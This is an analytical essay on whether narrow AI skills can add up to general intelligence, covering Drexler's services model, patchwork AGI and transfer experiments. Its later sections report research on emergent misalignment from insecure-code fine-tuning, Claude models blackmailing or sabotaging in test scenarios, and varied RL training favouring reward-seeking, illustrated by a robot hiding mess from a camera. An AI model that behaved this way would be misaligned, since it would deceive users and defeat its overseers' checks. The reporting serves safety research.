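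Cognitive scientists have since proposed a set of parts for the human mind, which Goertzel calls a "standard model" in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). It has modules for perception, movement, working memory, and long-term memory for facts and for skills. The modules communicate largely through working memory, and a cycle of about 50 milliseconds selects each action. This answers Brooks in outline, since it specifies both the parts and how they communicate. The model is still coarse, however, and Goertzel adds that close interaction between the modules is part of what makes people so intelligent.

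### A difference in kind

Goertzel is a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI. In 2014 he used the name "core AGI hypothesis" for the claim that building a broad intelligence that generalises strongly is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building a narrower one. Most researchers at the conferences he helped found work from some version of this hypothesis. He observes that deep learning enthusiasts tend to expect to reach broad intelligence by steadily improving existing networks.

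He considers the language models of mid-2023 still narrow, although their breadth made this hard to see. He calls them "closed-scope" systems, confined to kinds of task that people had already put on the internet. Human civilisation learned to do many of those tasks only in the last century, so it is open-ended in a way that a model trained on one snapshot of its writing is not.

The contrast is partly unfair, because it compares a single model with all of humanity over a century. The boundary is also hard to locate. Models solved olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, and those problems are new every year, though they arguably resemble old ones. Goertzel's hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified how different a task must be for success on it to count.

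Someone who believes that general intelligence differs in kind from narrow intelligence can still build a system from different kinds of parts. Goertzel's own project, OpenCog, combines logical reasoning, neural networks and evolutionary search, and he thinks language models could be a significant component of a human-level system. But OpenCog's designers make its methods work on one shared store of knowledge, so the parts are designed to fit together from the start, which is very different from connecting products that separate teams have already finished.

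### Why counting solved problems doesn't measure generality

Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a pocket calculator solves an almost unlimited number of problems. With two eight-digit numbers and four operations, it can solve about $4 \times 10^{16}$ different problems, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

Counting kinds of problem instead of single problems requires deciding where one kind ends and the next begins. Hendrycks and colleagues use a list of ten abilities whose boundaries come from tests of human intelligence, which reflect how abilities vary among people. Abilities may group quite differently in machines. For example, a database program can easily store information long-term and do arithmetic, but it can't hold a conversation.

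Roitblat's other objection is that a correct answer doesn't show how the solver reached it. His example is Bongard problems, in which the solver has to name a feature that six drawings share and six others lack. A researcher named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes, and it did fairly well on a simplified version. But Kharagorgiev had removed the open-ended part of the problem, so the network only had to choose which of two pictures belonged with a group of five.

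People choose the training data, the design of the network, the measure of success and the problem itself, and the machine then adjusts numbers. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He concludes that current models can't solve "insight" problems, which require a new way of looking at the question, unless someone has already published the answer. One of his examples asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. They can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners have the same colour.

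That conclusion was too strong, because many olympiad problems need this sort of insight and models have solved new ones. But an examiner had stated those problems precisely and knew how to recognise a solution. A general system would often have to do that work itself, so Roitblat has identified something that any collection of solved problems could lack.

### The brain as a large toolbox

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human generality may come from such a collection of parts, and he starts from the chemistry of single cells. A bacterium that can live in many environments makes far more enzymes than it needs in any one of them. Making the surplus uses resources, but it lets evolution find new combinations through small random changes. Similarly, in toy models of logic circuits, random rewiring can find new functions in a circuit with sixteen gates but gets stuck in one with four.

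Hanson suggests that the human brain followed the same strategy. It would hold a very large set of mental tools, together with some simple, general ways to search for useful combinations of them. Evolution did part of the searching, each person does more while growing up, and culture does the rest by passing on combinations that work. He cites several familiar facts in support:

- Young brains have a surplus of connections and prune them later.
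- Practice reduces the amount of brain that a task activates.
- People often recover abilities after an injury, and some live fairly normally with half a brain.

If he is right, AI researchers should mostly collect more and better tools. Progress would be fairly steady, with jumps when somebody found an unusually useful tool or when the collection became large enough for an important job.

A rival explanation fits these facts about equally well. A brain made of one flexible learning material would also prune its connections, grow more efficient with practice and reassign healthy tissue after an injury. Hanson's account also works only if its "simple general ways" of searching are very good. With 1,000 tools there are about 166 million possible sets of three, so anyone who copied the tools without the search method would not know which ones to use.

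*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* sets out this disagreement as two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, a single method works efficiently across most real problems. Under the ensemble hypothesis, no such method exists, and a general intelligence consists of many narrow problem-solvers plus procedures for choosing between them, combining their results and making new ones. The compact hypothesis predicts more transfer between tasks and faster progress, because an improvement in one field would carry over to the rest, whereas an ensemble would have to be improved one field at a time.

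The essay cites human vision as evidence for the ensemble. People with damage to one small region of the brain can lose the ability to tell faces apart while still recognising objects, and people with a very rare condition can tell faces apart but not recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. As evidence on the other side, the essay notes that in people born blind, the visual part of the brain takes on other work, such as reading braille. A general learner may therefore build the specialised machinery, and both hypotheses could be partly true.

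The two hypotheses become nearly the same once the ensemble can make new narrow solvers on demand. A procedure that can build a good solver for almost any problem is a general method, even if the solvers it builds are called narrow.

### How a list of services could become general

The engineer Eric Drexler made that procedure the centre of his model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI as a growing range of services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client, such as translation, driving or engineering design. No fixed list of services is general, because somebody will always ask for something that isn't on it. But developing a new service is also a task, and Drexler argues that AI can do this too.

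If the robot's owner asks for backgammon and the company has no backgammon program, Drexler's system would respond in stages:

1. It represents the request as a set of coordinates in which similar tasks lie close together, and looks for an existing service nearby. It finds chess, which isn't near enough.
2. It passes the request to a service that trains new models. This service takes the rules of backgammon, lets a program play itself and produces a player. The first request is slow and costly.
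3. The robot can't yet shake a dice cup, and no standard training method produces that skill. A research service therefore looks for suitable data, a network design and a training method, at still greater cost.
4. The system tests the new skills and adds them to the list, so the next customer who wants backgammon gets it at once.

In symbols, let $S_0$ be the set of tasks that the original services can do, and let $D(S)$ be the tasks for which a system with services $S$ can develop a new one. Then

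$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup D(S_k)$$

and the set can keep growing, since new services may help to develop others. The length of the original list hardly matters. What matters is where the growth stops. If the development services work only for tasks with exact rules and automatic scoring, the system will eventually play every board game and still be unable to tidy a bedroom. If they work for nearly anything a person can learn, the whole system counts as AGI.

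Drexler argues that development is no more a single ability than an engineering firm is a single person. It consists of interpreting requests, asking for clarification, proposing designs, building, testing, monitoring and upgrading, and different systems can do each of these. He is therefore not just relabelling general intelligence as a service, though it can look that way. He also argues that machines will come to do all of these tasks. Advances in AI will gradually automate every human task, the tasks of AI research are human tasks, and so AI will gradually automate AI research. The conclusion follows, but he introduces the first premise "by hypothesis", and anyone who thinks that integration resists piecemeal automation will reject it. His model shows how general ability could come from many services, but it can't show that gradual automation will eventually cover every task.

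Drexler's development services would have to take over most of the human work behind what Roitblat calls "anthropogenic debt". They would need to identify missing skills, turn vague wishes into definite problems and set the criteria for success. In 2019 Drexler expected that people would, for some time, continue to define the range of options that automated searches explore.

Drexler's model also separates learning from performance. People do both with the same brain, but a company can train a system in one place and copy the finished skill to a million robots. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories, and notes that we would still call this person intelligent. Likewise, a robot whose skills were set at the factory could be part of a general system even if it never learned anything itself.

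### What foundation models did to the services picture

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2. Many readers took it to mean that companies would build a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest. Foundation models made that approach wasteful. Suppose, with invented figures, that automating any one task from scratch costs a trillion dollars, while a general model costs 999 billion and each adaptation of it costs one billion. The first task costs a trillion dollars either way, but a hundred tasks cost 100 trillion by the first method and about 1.1 trillion by the second. Under the second method, companies would automate almost nothing for a long time and then automate many tasks quickly.

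In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report and judged that its general model still fitted, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single technology now translated, summarised, wrote code and answered medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a broad model to a focused role. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that the new models weakened his claim that a single broad system would be more complicated to build than a set of services.

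Foundation models also ease the problem of interfaces. Services adapted from the same model share much of their vocabulary and background knowledge, and can communicate in ordinary language. For example, the chess robot's vision program could report that the piece on f4 is probably a bishop but might be a pawn. But most of these services' breadth comes from one training run, so their success is weak evidence that assembling independent solutions works.

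By January 2026 Drexler was emphasising systems made of several models. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of two years of essays, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and notes that systems with many components have become dominant. He compares them to an institution in which planners propose, managers choose, teams carry out limited tasks and monitors report problems. Institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody in them understood everything. Such a system would be able to carry out long projects without any component forming a lasting intention of its own, because the plans, budgets and reviews would keep the work on course.

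The comparison with institutions is weaker than it looks, because an institution's members are already generally intelligent. When a specification is wrong, an engineer notices something odd and phones a colleague in another department. People routinely repair bad interfaces this way, even though nobody lists it as a task. A system of narrow services would need a component that did the same.

In *The Resource Frame*, from the same month, Drexler argues that people expect AI to arrive as a single creature because evolution produced intelligence only in creatures. Animals must keep themselves alive, act without instructions and reproduce, or their lineage dies out. Software doesn't need to do any of these, and its developers can store, copy and update it from outside. He concludes that building one unified autonomous agent "seems useless, or worse". His argument is a good reason not to assume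 that AI must be organised like an animal. It doesn't settle whether a collection of services would match a unified agent at everything, which depends on how well the services handle unexpected situations.

### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's services come from deliberate development. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider whether general intelligence might first appear without anyone designing it, in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. The agents would have complementary skills and tools, and would pass each task to whichever could do it best. If no single agent could do a task, they would divide it or work on it together.

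In one example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income, agent D runs code to find trends, and agent A writes the summary. Together they can produce an analysis that none could produce alone.

Tomašev and colleagues think economic incentives favour this arrangement, because a customer with a simple task won't pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist will do. They also point to shared standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which let agents find and use each other's tools. General ability could build up slowly as agents joined the network, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduced a better program for dividing up work. It might appear without a central coordinator if agents could find each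 other and buy the skills they lacked.

The protocols cover only part of what Brooks meant by an interface, because they specify how one agent sends a request to another but not what the request should contain. Suppose a footnote in one filing explains that most of the year's profit came from selling a building. Agent C extracts the correct profit, D computes a correct trend from it, and A reports that business is booming. The report is wrong even though each agent did its job, because C was not told that D would need the footnote.

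The example is also less of a patchwork than it seems, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. One capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code could write the same report. A better test, suggested by Tomašev and colleagues, is whether a network routinely solves tasks that no single member can, across enough fields to count as general. A network that passed would be good evidence for assembly. If a network's best member did nearly as well alone, the generality would lie in that member. Tomašev and colleagues also say that people might do some narrow tasks for the network, and acknowledge that human help could make the whole idea trivial.

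### Combining by hand or by search

Clune wrote in 2019 that nearly all machine-learning research was following a two-phase plan that few people stated openly. Researchers would first discover the building blocks of intelligence, and someone would later put them together. Most papers introduced or refined one block, and hardly anyone was working on combining them.

His partial list has 58 blocks. Many are techniques, such as ways of normalising the signals in a network, and others are closer to abilities, such as planning and modelling other minds. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had used about six to thirteen blocks. If each block is either present or absent, thirteen blocks allow $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ combinations and 58 allow about $3 \times 10^{17}$, not counting different versions of a block or ways to connect them. He also saw a social obstacle, because scientists are rewarded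 for working in small teams that publish several papers a year, while joining everything might take a large team many years, like the Apollo programme.

Clune proposes letting a search process combine the parts instead. He bases this on the history of machine vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand and failed. They then designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole task, which worked better and carried over to more problems. Clune expects AI research itself to follow the same pattern. He considers training environments the hardest thing for such a search to generate, and the least studied.

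A search of this kind scores whole systems, so it discards combinations of blocks that work badly together, and no one has to understand how the blocks interact. Natural selection made animals' parts fit together in the same way. Both have the drawback that every trial needs a complete system that has had time to learn. Clune thought either the search or joining parts by hand could succeed first, but that the search was more likely to. He wanted researchers to pursue both, partly because a search might produce a machine that nobody understood, whereas people who had joined the parts by hand would know what each one did.

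Language models were built in a way that falls between the two. Engineers chose a fairly small number of blocks by hand, including attention and normalisation, and left out others that had looked promising. Training then produced abilities that Clune had listed as separate blocks, such as some capacity to reason about what other people believe. The second phase never took the form he feared, because the engineers were joining techniques inside one network rather than finished abilities.

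### Giving up generality as the goal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AGI is the wrong goal. They question whether humans are truly general, although AGI is often defined as AI that can do everything a human can. They want AI to specialise and to aim for superhuman performance in each speciality. In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability.

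Kilov has a similar doubt about human generality but would settle for a big enough collection of specialist programs. Goldfeder and colleagues include the ability to acquire skills in their definition, so a large collection that had stopped learning would not qualify. A system that met their definition would nearly satisfy the common definition of AGI that includes learning, so part of the dispute is about words. A developer who accepted their view would focus less on counting the skills a system already has and more on measuring how much time and data it needs to become excellent at a new one.

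### A worked example of coverage

A simple calculation shows how much depends on acquiring missing skills. Suppose a job consists of 100 different tasks, and each has a 98% chance of being one for which the system already has a trained skill. If the chances are independent, the probability that the system has every skill it needs is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

On average only two skills are missing, yet the system can finish the job alone only about one time in eight. To raise that to 90% by training more skills in advance, developers would have to increase coverage of each task from 98% to 99.9%. They would need to remove 19 of every 20 gaps, and the remaining gaps are likely to be rare and peculiar. Patel doubts that developers can train every skill a job needs beforehand.

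If the system can learn a missing skill on the spot with probability $r$, its chance of handling each task rises to $0.98 + 0.02r$. Handing the task to another system has the same effect if $r$ is the chance that the other system can do it.

| What happens when a skill is missing | Chance of handling each task | Chance of handling all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13% |
| The system learns half of the missing skills | 99% | 37% |
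| The system learns nine in ten | 99.8% | 82% |
| A second system with 98% coverage and unrelated gaps takes over | 99.96% | 96% |
| A second system takes over but lacks half of the same skills | 99% | 37% |
| A second system with unrelated gaps takes over, but the first notices only 80% of its own gaps | 99.57% | 65% |

Handing over work between two systems is very effective when their gaps are unrelated, which is the best case for a patchwork of agents. Systems adapted from the same foundation model probably share many gaps, so the 96% may greatly overstate the benefit of adding more of them. A system that learns nine in ten of its missing skills does nearly as well on its own as one with a partner whose gaps are unrelated. Each skill it keeps also raises its coverage for the next job.

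Independence is a strong assumption. With the same 98% average, the gaps could all fall in 2% of the jobs, leaving the system with every skill it needs for the rest. Or every job could contain exactly two gaps, and the system would never finish one alone. Real gaps probably cluster to some extent. A robot that can't handle wet cloth will fail at several parts of the laundry but no part of a chess game, so 13% is likely too low for jobs as a whole, though too high for the laundry.

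The calculation also treats having a skill as the same as using it successfully, and it leaves out mistakes made in passing work from one task to the next. The financial agents had every skill they needed and still produced a misleading report. No agent had noticed that anything was missing, so none would have started learning or handing over work.

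## What training experiments show about skills adding up

The hundred-task calculation assumed that a system either has a skill or lacks it, and ignored the possibility that learning one skill changes the chance of having another. If chess practice also made the household robot better at backgammon, its makers could train it for a whole job with far fewer lessons. But adding skills might never produce a general system if learning backgammon made the robot worse at chess. Researchers can check for both effects by training a model on some tasks and testing it on others.

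### How to measure transfer

The experimenter needs at least three copies of the same model. One gets no extra training, one trains on skill A, and one trains on skill B. All three then take a test of B. If they score $s_0$, $s_A$ and $s_B$, a simple measure of transfer is

$$T = \frac{s_A - s_0}{s_B - s_0}$$

A value of 1 means practising A helped with B as much as practising B did. Zero means it made no difference, and a negative value means interference. Suppose a robot makes beds properly 20% of the time, 35% after lessons in folding laundry, and 50% after lessons in making beds. Then $T = 15/30 = 0.5$, so the laundry lessons helped half as much as the bed-making lessons.

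Training a fourth copy on both skills tests whether one network can hold both at once. If this copy is worse at making beds than the copy that practised only beds, despite having had as many bed-making lessons, the laundry lessons interfered.

### One network for 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The developers converted all the data, from words to joint movements, into one kind of sequence, and the same weights processed all of it. Gato learned its games and robot tasks mostly by imitating recordings of specialised agents that could already do them.

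Gato reached at least half of the expert score on about 450 tasks, so one fairly small network can hold hundreds of skills. There was less evidence that the skills helped one another. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a similar network trained only on Atari did so on 44. That doesn't prove that learning other skills interfered with Gato's play, because all of the Atari network's capacity and training went to those games.

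DeepMind also kept four tasks out of the training data and then gave Gato a few demonstrations of each. Gato's earlier training helped it learn some simulated control tasks, but not the Atari game Boxing. The developers suspected that Boxing looks too different from everything else Gato had seen.

### What mathematics practice does for other skills

Language models are a better place to look for transfer because they start with broad knowledge that many tasks share. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family and trained it only on mathematics problems, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

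The table gives average scores in per cent. The other reasoning tests cover science, programming, planning and medicine. The remaining tests cover conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting invented facts.

| Tests | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
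| Other reasoning, without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Other abilities | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both methods taught mathematics well, but supervised training halved the scores on other abilities, while reinforcement learning raised them. Whether learning mathematics helps or harms a model's other abilities therefore depends on the training method. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference when they tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained.

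The planning test may exaggerate the gain in other reasoning. Scores on it rose from 10.7% to more than 65% under either method, which accounts for most of the apparent gain. The starting model had been trained to predict text but not to answer questions, so it may have scored that low because it often failed to put its answer in the expected form. Without this test, supervised training gained less than one point and reinforcement learning gained about ten. Most of those ten points came from science and programming. None of the models had practised these subjects directly, so the study can't show how much better direct practice would have been.

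Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves a model from where it started. Reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than supervised training did, and it mostly affected words such as "but" and "so", which organise an argument. Supervised training also changed many words unrelated to the task. The explanation is plausible, because a model that writes its own solutions never has to imitate another model's style. But it fits their measurements of the network's internal activity less well. On the tests outside reasoning, one supervised model had moved only slightly further than the reinforcement-learning model (38.2 against 36.9 on their scale), yet its score had halved.

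### Six fields compared

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 automatically scored problems in a dataset called Guru. The problems cover mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation", in which the model predicts what a program will do without running it. To test transfer between fields, the researchers took 3,000 problems from each field and trained copies of two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each field separately and on all six together.

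The model got noticeably better at mathematics, programming and science when it practised other fields, but it improved little at logic, simulation and working with tables unless it practised them directly. In the fields that benefited, scores rose most on the easier tests. Practice in other fields helped much less with hard competition mathematics and hard programming problems, and hardly at all with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out a new rule each time.

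The copy trained on all six fields did about as well in each as the copy trained only on that field, and sometimes better. Both had trained on the same 3,000 problems in that field, so the 15,000 from other fields caused no obvious interference. Cheng and colleagues warn that this might change with more fields, and six kinds of written problem are much more alike than chess and laundry are.

Training a model only on hard problems in one subject can make it worse at another. When the smaller model was trained only on difficult mathematics, it scored 58.4% on one competition test, compared with 52.1% when trained on a normal mixture. But its score on an easy programming test was 73.1%, down from 82.3% with the normal mixture.

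They then trained the same two Qwen models on the whole dataset and compared the results with models that other groups had trained from the same starting point, mainly on mathematics. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter models, in per cent:

| Test | Trained on six fields | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | SimpleRL (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
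| Basic programming (HumanEval) | 90.9 | 84.3 | 81.3 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 45.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 82.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 55.5 | 38.3 | 55.3 |
| Mixed test (LiveBench) | 34.3 | 28.8 | 28.3 |

A zebra puzzle gives clues such as "the man in the red house keeps a dog" and asks who owns what. The mathematics models scored almost nothing on these puzzles, although solving one takes the kind of step-by-step deduction they had practised. Formatting may explain part of this. The test gives partial credit, so even careless guesses should earn something. Scores near zero probably mean the models seldom gave an answer the scoring program could read.

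The last two rows are meant to test abilities outside the six fields. LiveBench may not do this well, because it includes zebra puzzles and questions about tables, which are close to the training data. Following instructions is further from that data, and the broad model did no better at it than one of the mathematics models. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on all six fields scored slightly below a rival on both tests. Training on six fields made the model good at those fields, but there was little sign that it had improved at everything.

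### Whether training adds a skill or draws it out

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen improves at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects because its pretraining data contained so much about them. Reinforcement learning would then draw out knowledge that the model already had but seldom used. The pretraining data contained far fewer logic grids, so the model had to learn to solve them. This remains a hypothesis because nobody varied the pretraining data, but other experiments support it. Some researchers have improved Qwen models at mathematics with rewards given at random, or even for wrong answers. If random rewards can improve a model's mathematics, then its improvement after training on programming is weak evidence that programming taught it any mathematics.

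Researchers try to separate the two explanations by giving a model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in only 5% of its attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If an untrained model catches up with the trained one when both get many tries, the untrained model could already find the solutions, and training only made them more frequent.

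On competition mathematics, the smaller Qwen model caught up at 64 tries, but the larger one never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models stayed ahead of their untrained versions, so training seems to have added something there. Cheng and colleagues advise caution with this measure because the results also depend on how much randomness the experimenter allows in word selection.

The difference matters for whether general intelligence can be built by solving narrow problems one at a time. If training mostly draws out what a model absorbed from text, skills will appear to support one another wherever human writing is plentiful, but the pattern will not extend to tasks that people have written little about, such as handling wet laundry.

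### More environments and unfamiliar tasks

The tests so far measure how practice in one or a few fields affects performance in others. Experiments from 2026 come closer to testing whether narrow skills add up to general intelligence, because they keep adding practice and measure performance on tests the model did not train on. They use RL environments, meaning simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as a mock airline database that an agent can search and change.

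*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to give an agent more practice: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and more environments, each with its own rules. A developer could ask the airline agent to change a thousand different bookings without showing it a hospital's records. The paper argues that agents trained in a fixed set of environments often fail when the rules change.

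*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured these separately in 18 combinations of model, training method and field. Adding environments helped most in every one, followed by adding tasks and then attempts. With few environments, extra tasks brought almost no gain. The paper describes the results with power laws, in which a quantity $D$ reduces its part of the remaining error in proportion to $D^{-\alpha}$. For a small Qwen model the exponents were 0.38 for environments, 0.23 for tasks and 0.10 for attempts. (That model trained on mathematics and programming, where "environments" means different structures of problem.)

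These exponents imply that the number of environments needed rises steeply as the target error falls. At an exponent of 0.38, halving the error due to too few environments takes about six times as many, and cutting it to a tenth takes over 400 times as many. The hundred-task job in the previous section required developers to remove 19 of every 20 gaps. If gaps shrank at the same rate as this error, developers would need about 2,700 times as many environments. Nobody has tested the law over anything close to that range, so the error might fall faster or slower than the law predicts.

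*Agent-World* (2026) provides the most detailed curve, having trained models in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Scores for finding answers on the web rose most, from 7% to 47%, and scores for working with a database rose from 4.8% to 19.9%. Gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller afterwards.

Other experiments on tool use gave similar curves. In *EnvScaler* (2026), the biggest improvement came from the first 20 environments, although that test used supervised examples instead of rewards. *EnvFactory* (2026) compared 50, 75 and 85 environments and also found shrinking gains. Much of the early improvement may come from learning how to call a tool at all, which an agent needs to learn only once.

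Programming has shown no such slowdown yet. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) trained agents to rebuild entire software projects and tested them on writing a project from a description. Scores rose from 23.8% with no such training to 36.5% with 3,000 environments and 46.4% with 5,577. The paper says that gains became more pronounced after 3,000 environments, but its figures show a nearly steady rate, with 4.2 points per thousand environments before that mark and 3.8 after it. The training and the test both involve producing a complete project. The result therefore shows that more practice at one kind of long task keeps improving performance on it, but doesn't show that the improvement carries over to other kinds of task.

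Adding environments usually means more training, which could itself explain the improvement. *SCALER* (2026) controls for this by keeping the training budget fixed while raising the number of environments from 8 to 2,739. The added variety still improved two small Qwen models' scores on five reasoning tests, even though the models had less practice in each environment and spent less time on its harder levels.

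### How unfamiliar the tests are

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that most agents trained with reinforcement learning are tested on tasks and interfaces like those they trained on. An agent that learned to book flights and can then handle hotel reservations has transferred some of what it learned, but a general system would have to cope with much larger changes.

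*EnvScaler* compared the topics and tools of each training environment with those in one of its tests, and found that similarity did not explain most of the improvement. The agents seem to have learned habits that are useful with many tools, such as checking what a request requires before acting. However, the comparison relied on written descriptions, so it could have missed similarities between environments that have different topics but need the same sequence of steps.

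*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tested a larger change of subject, from programming to mathematics. It trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 real programming problems and another on 20,000 artificial ones divided among four environments. In one environment the model had to work out a program from examples, and in others it had to infer a program's inputs or outputs or find inputs that would make a program fail. The copy trained in the four environments did better on mathematics, which neither had trained on, despite having fewer problems. Doubts about random rewards apply less to this result because they affect Qwen models much more than other families, including Llama. But the experiment changed both the variety and the source of the problems, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

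### Training specialists and then merging them

Few experiments have built skills separately and then combined them, as the assembly argument proposes. *SEAgent* (2025) did this with agents that operate ordinary computer programs. A single agent trained on several programs at once did worse than specialists trained on one program each, apparently because practice with one program interfered with learning another.

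The developers next tried training the specialists first, recording their successes, and training a single model to imitate all of them. After more reinforcement learning across the programs, this model beat both the agent trained on everything from the start and the specialists taken together.

That supports working on one problem at a time, with some restrictions. The specialists all came from the same foundation model and worked through the same kind of screen, so their skills were already in a compatible form. The household robot's company, by contrast, tried to connect finished products from different makers. The merged model also needed further practice on the combined job, which fits Clune's warning that modules that work alone may not work together.

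### Narrow lessons with broad effects

The effects of training can also spread much further than anyone intended. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or deceptive answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

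The harm depended on the apparent reason for the flawed code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model wrote the same code but still behaved well elsewhere, so the code alone doesn't explain the harm. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from human writing what sort of character secretly sabotages people, and the examples made it act more like that character in general.

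Training on examples that closely match a test can fail to improve behaviour in other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test made of fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that used other situations.

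Training examples much less similar to the test worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical problem and Claude gives advice, so the AI has no action to take and nothing to gain. Three million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of this advice had the same effect as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the reasoning was essential. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its written principles, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

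Both experiments concern conduct, which may spread more easily than skill. A model can become more honest everywhere by changing one general tendency, but it can't learn to fold shirts that way. The experiments do show that surface similarity between tasks is a poor guide to transfer, so a forecaster who relies on it could badly overestimate or underestimate how far a skill will carry.

### What varied training selects for

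If practice in many environments makes agents more general, it matters which general strategies they learn. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research give a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

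A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each rewarded use of a strategy doubles its weight in the model, and training consists of 30 updates. A trick that works in only one environment starts out a million times as common as a strategy that works everywhere. If all 30 updates are in that environment, both strategies double 30 times and the trick remains a million times as common. If the updates are divided evenly among ten environments, the trick doubles three times and grows eightfold, while the general strategy doubles 30 times and grows about a billionfold. The general strategy ends up more than a hundred times as common as the trick.

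This helps explain why adding environments did more for agents than adding tasks, and it offers some hope that many narrow lessons can produce general ability. With enough variety, a model can do better by learning what the lessons have in common than by memorising each one. However, the calculation assumes that the model already tries the general strategy occasionally, because reinforcement learning can't reward a strategy the model never tries.

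Some strategies that work everywhere are unwelcome. Every RL environment has automatic scoring, so working out what the scorer rewards is useful in all of them, and van der Weij and colleagues give reward-seeking as an example of what varied training would favour. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in the training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

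That makes the results on unfamiliar tasks harder to interpret, because those tests also use automatic scoring. Suppose the household robot's company trains it in a thousand simulated homes, where its score depends on whether a camera above each room shows a clear floor. The robot might learn to tidy, or to push toys under the bed, out of the camera's view. Either strategy would earn a high score in a simulated home the robot had never visited, so only its owner would find out which one it had learned.

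## Whether systems that form and pursue intentions are harder to train

People who doubt that general intelligence can be assembled from parts often have in mind work that requires pursuing a goal for days, and they expect training for it to be much harder than training for chess, vision or speech. Suppose a robot's owner asks it on Monday to have the spare room ready for a guest on Friday. The robot has to keep that goal for four days while it does other errands, and nobody will know until Friday evening whether it succeeded. If the task were only to tidy a floor, a camera could check the result within minutes.

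### What an intention demands

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want to go to a concert tonight and also want to stay at home, but can't sensibly intend to do both. People need intentions because they can't reconsider everything at every moment, and because what they do today has to fit what they will do later. Applied to the robot, his account makes four demands:

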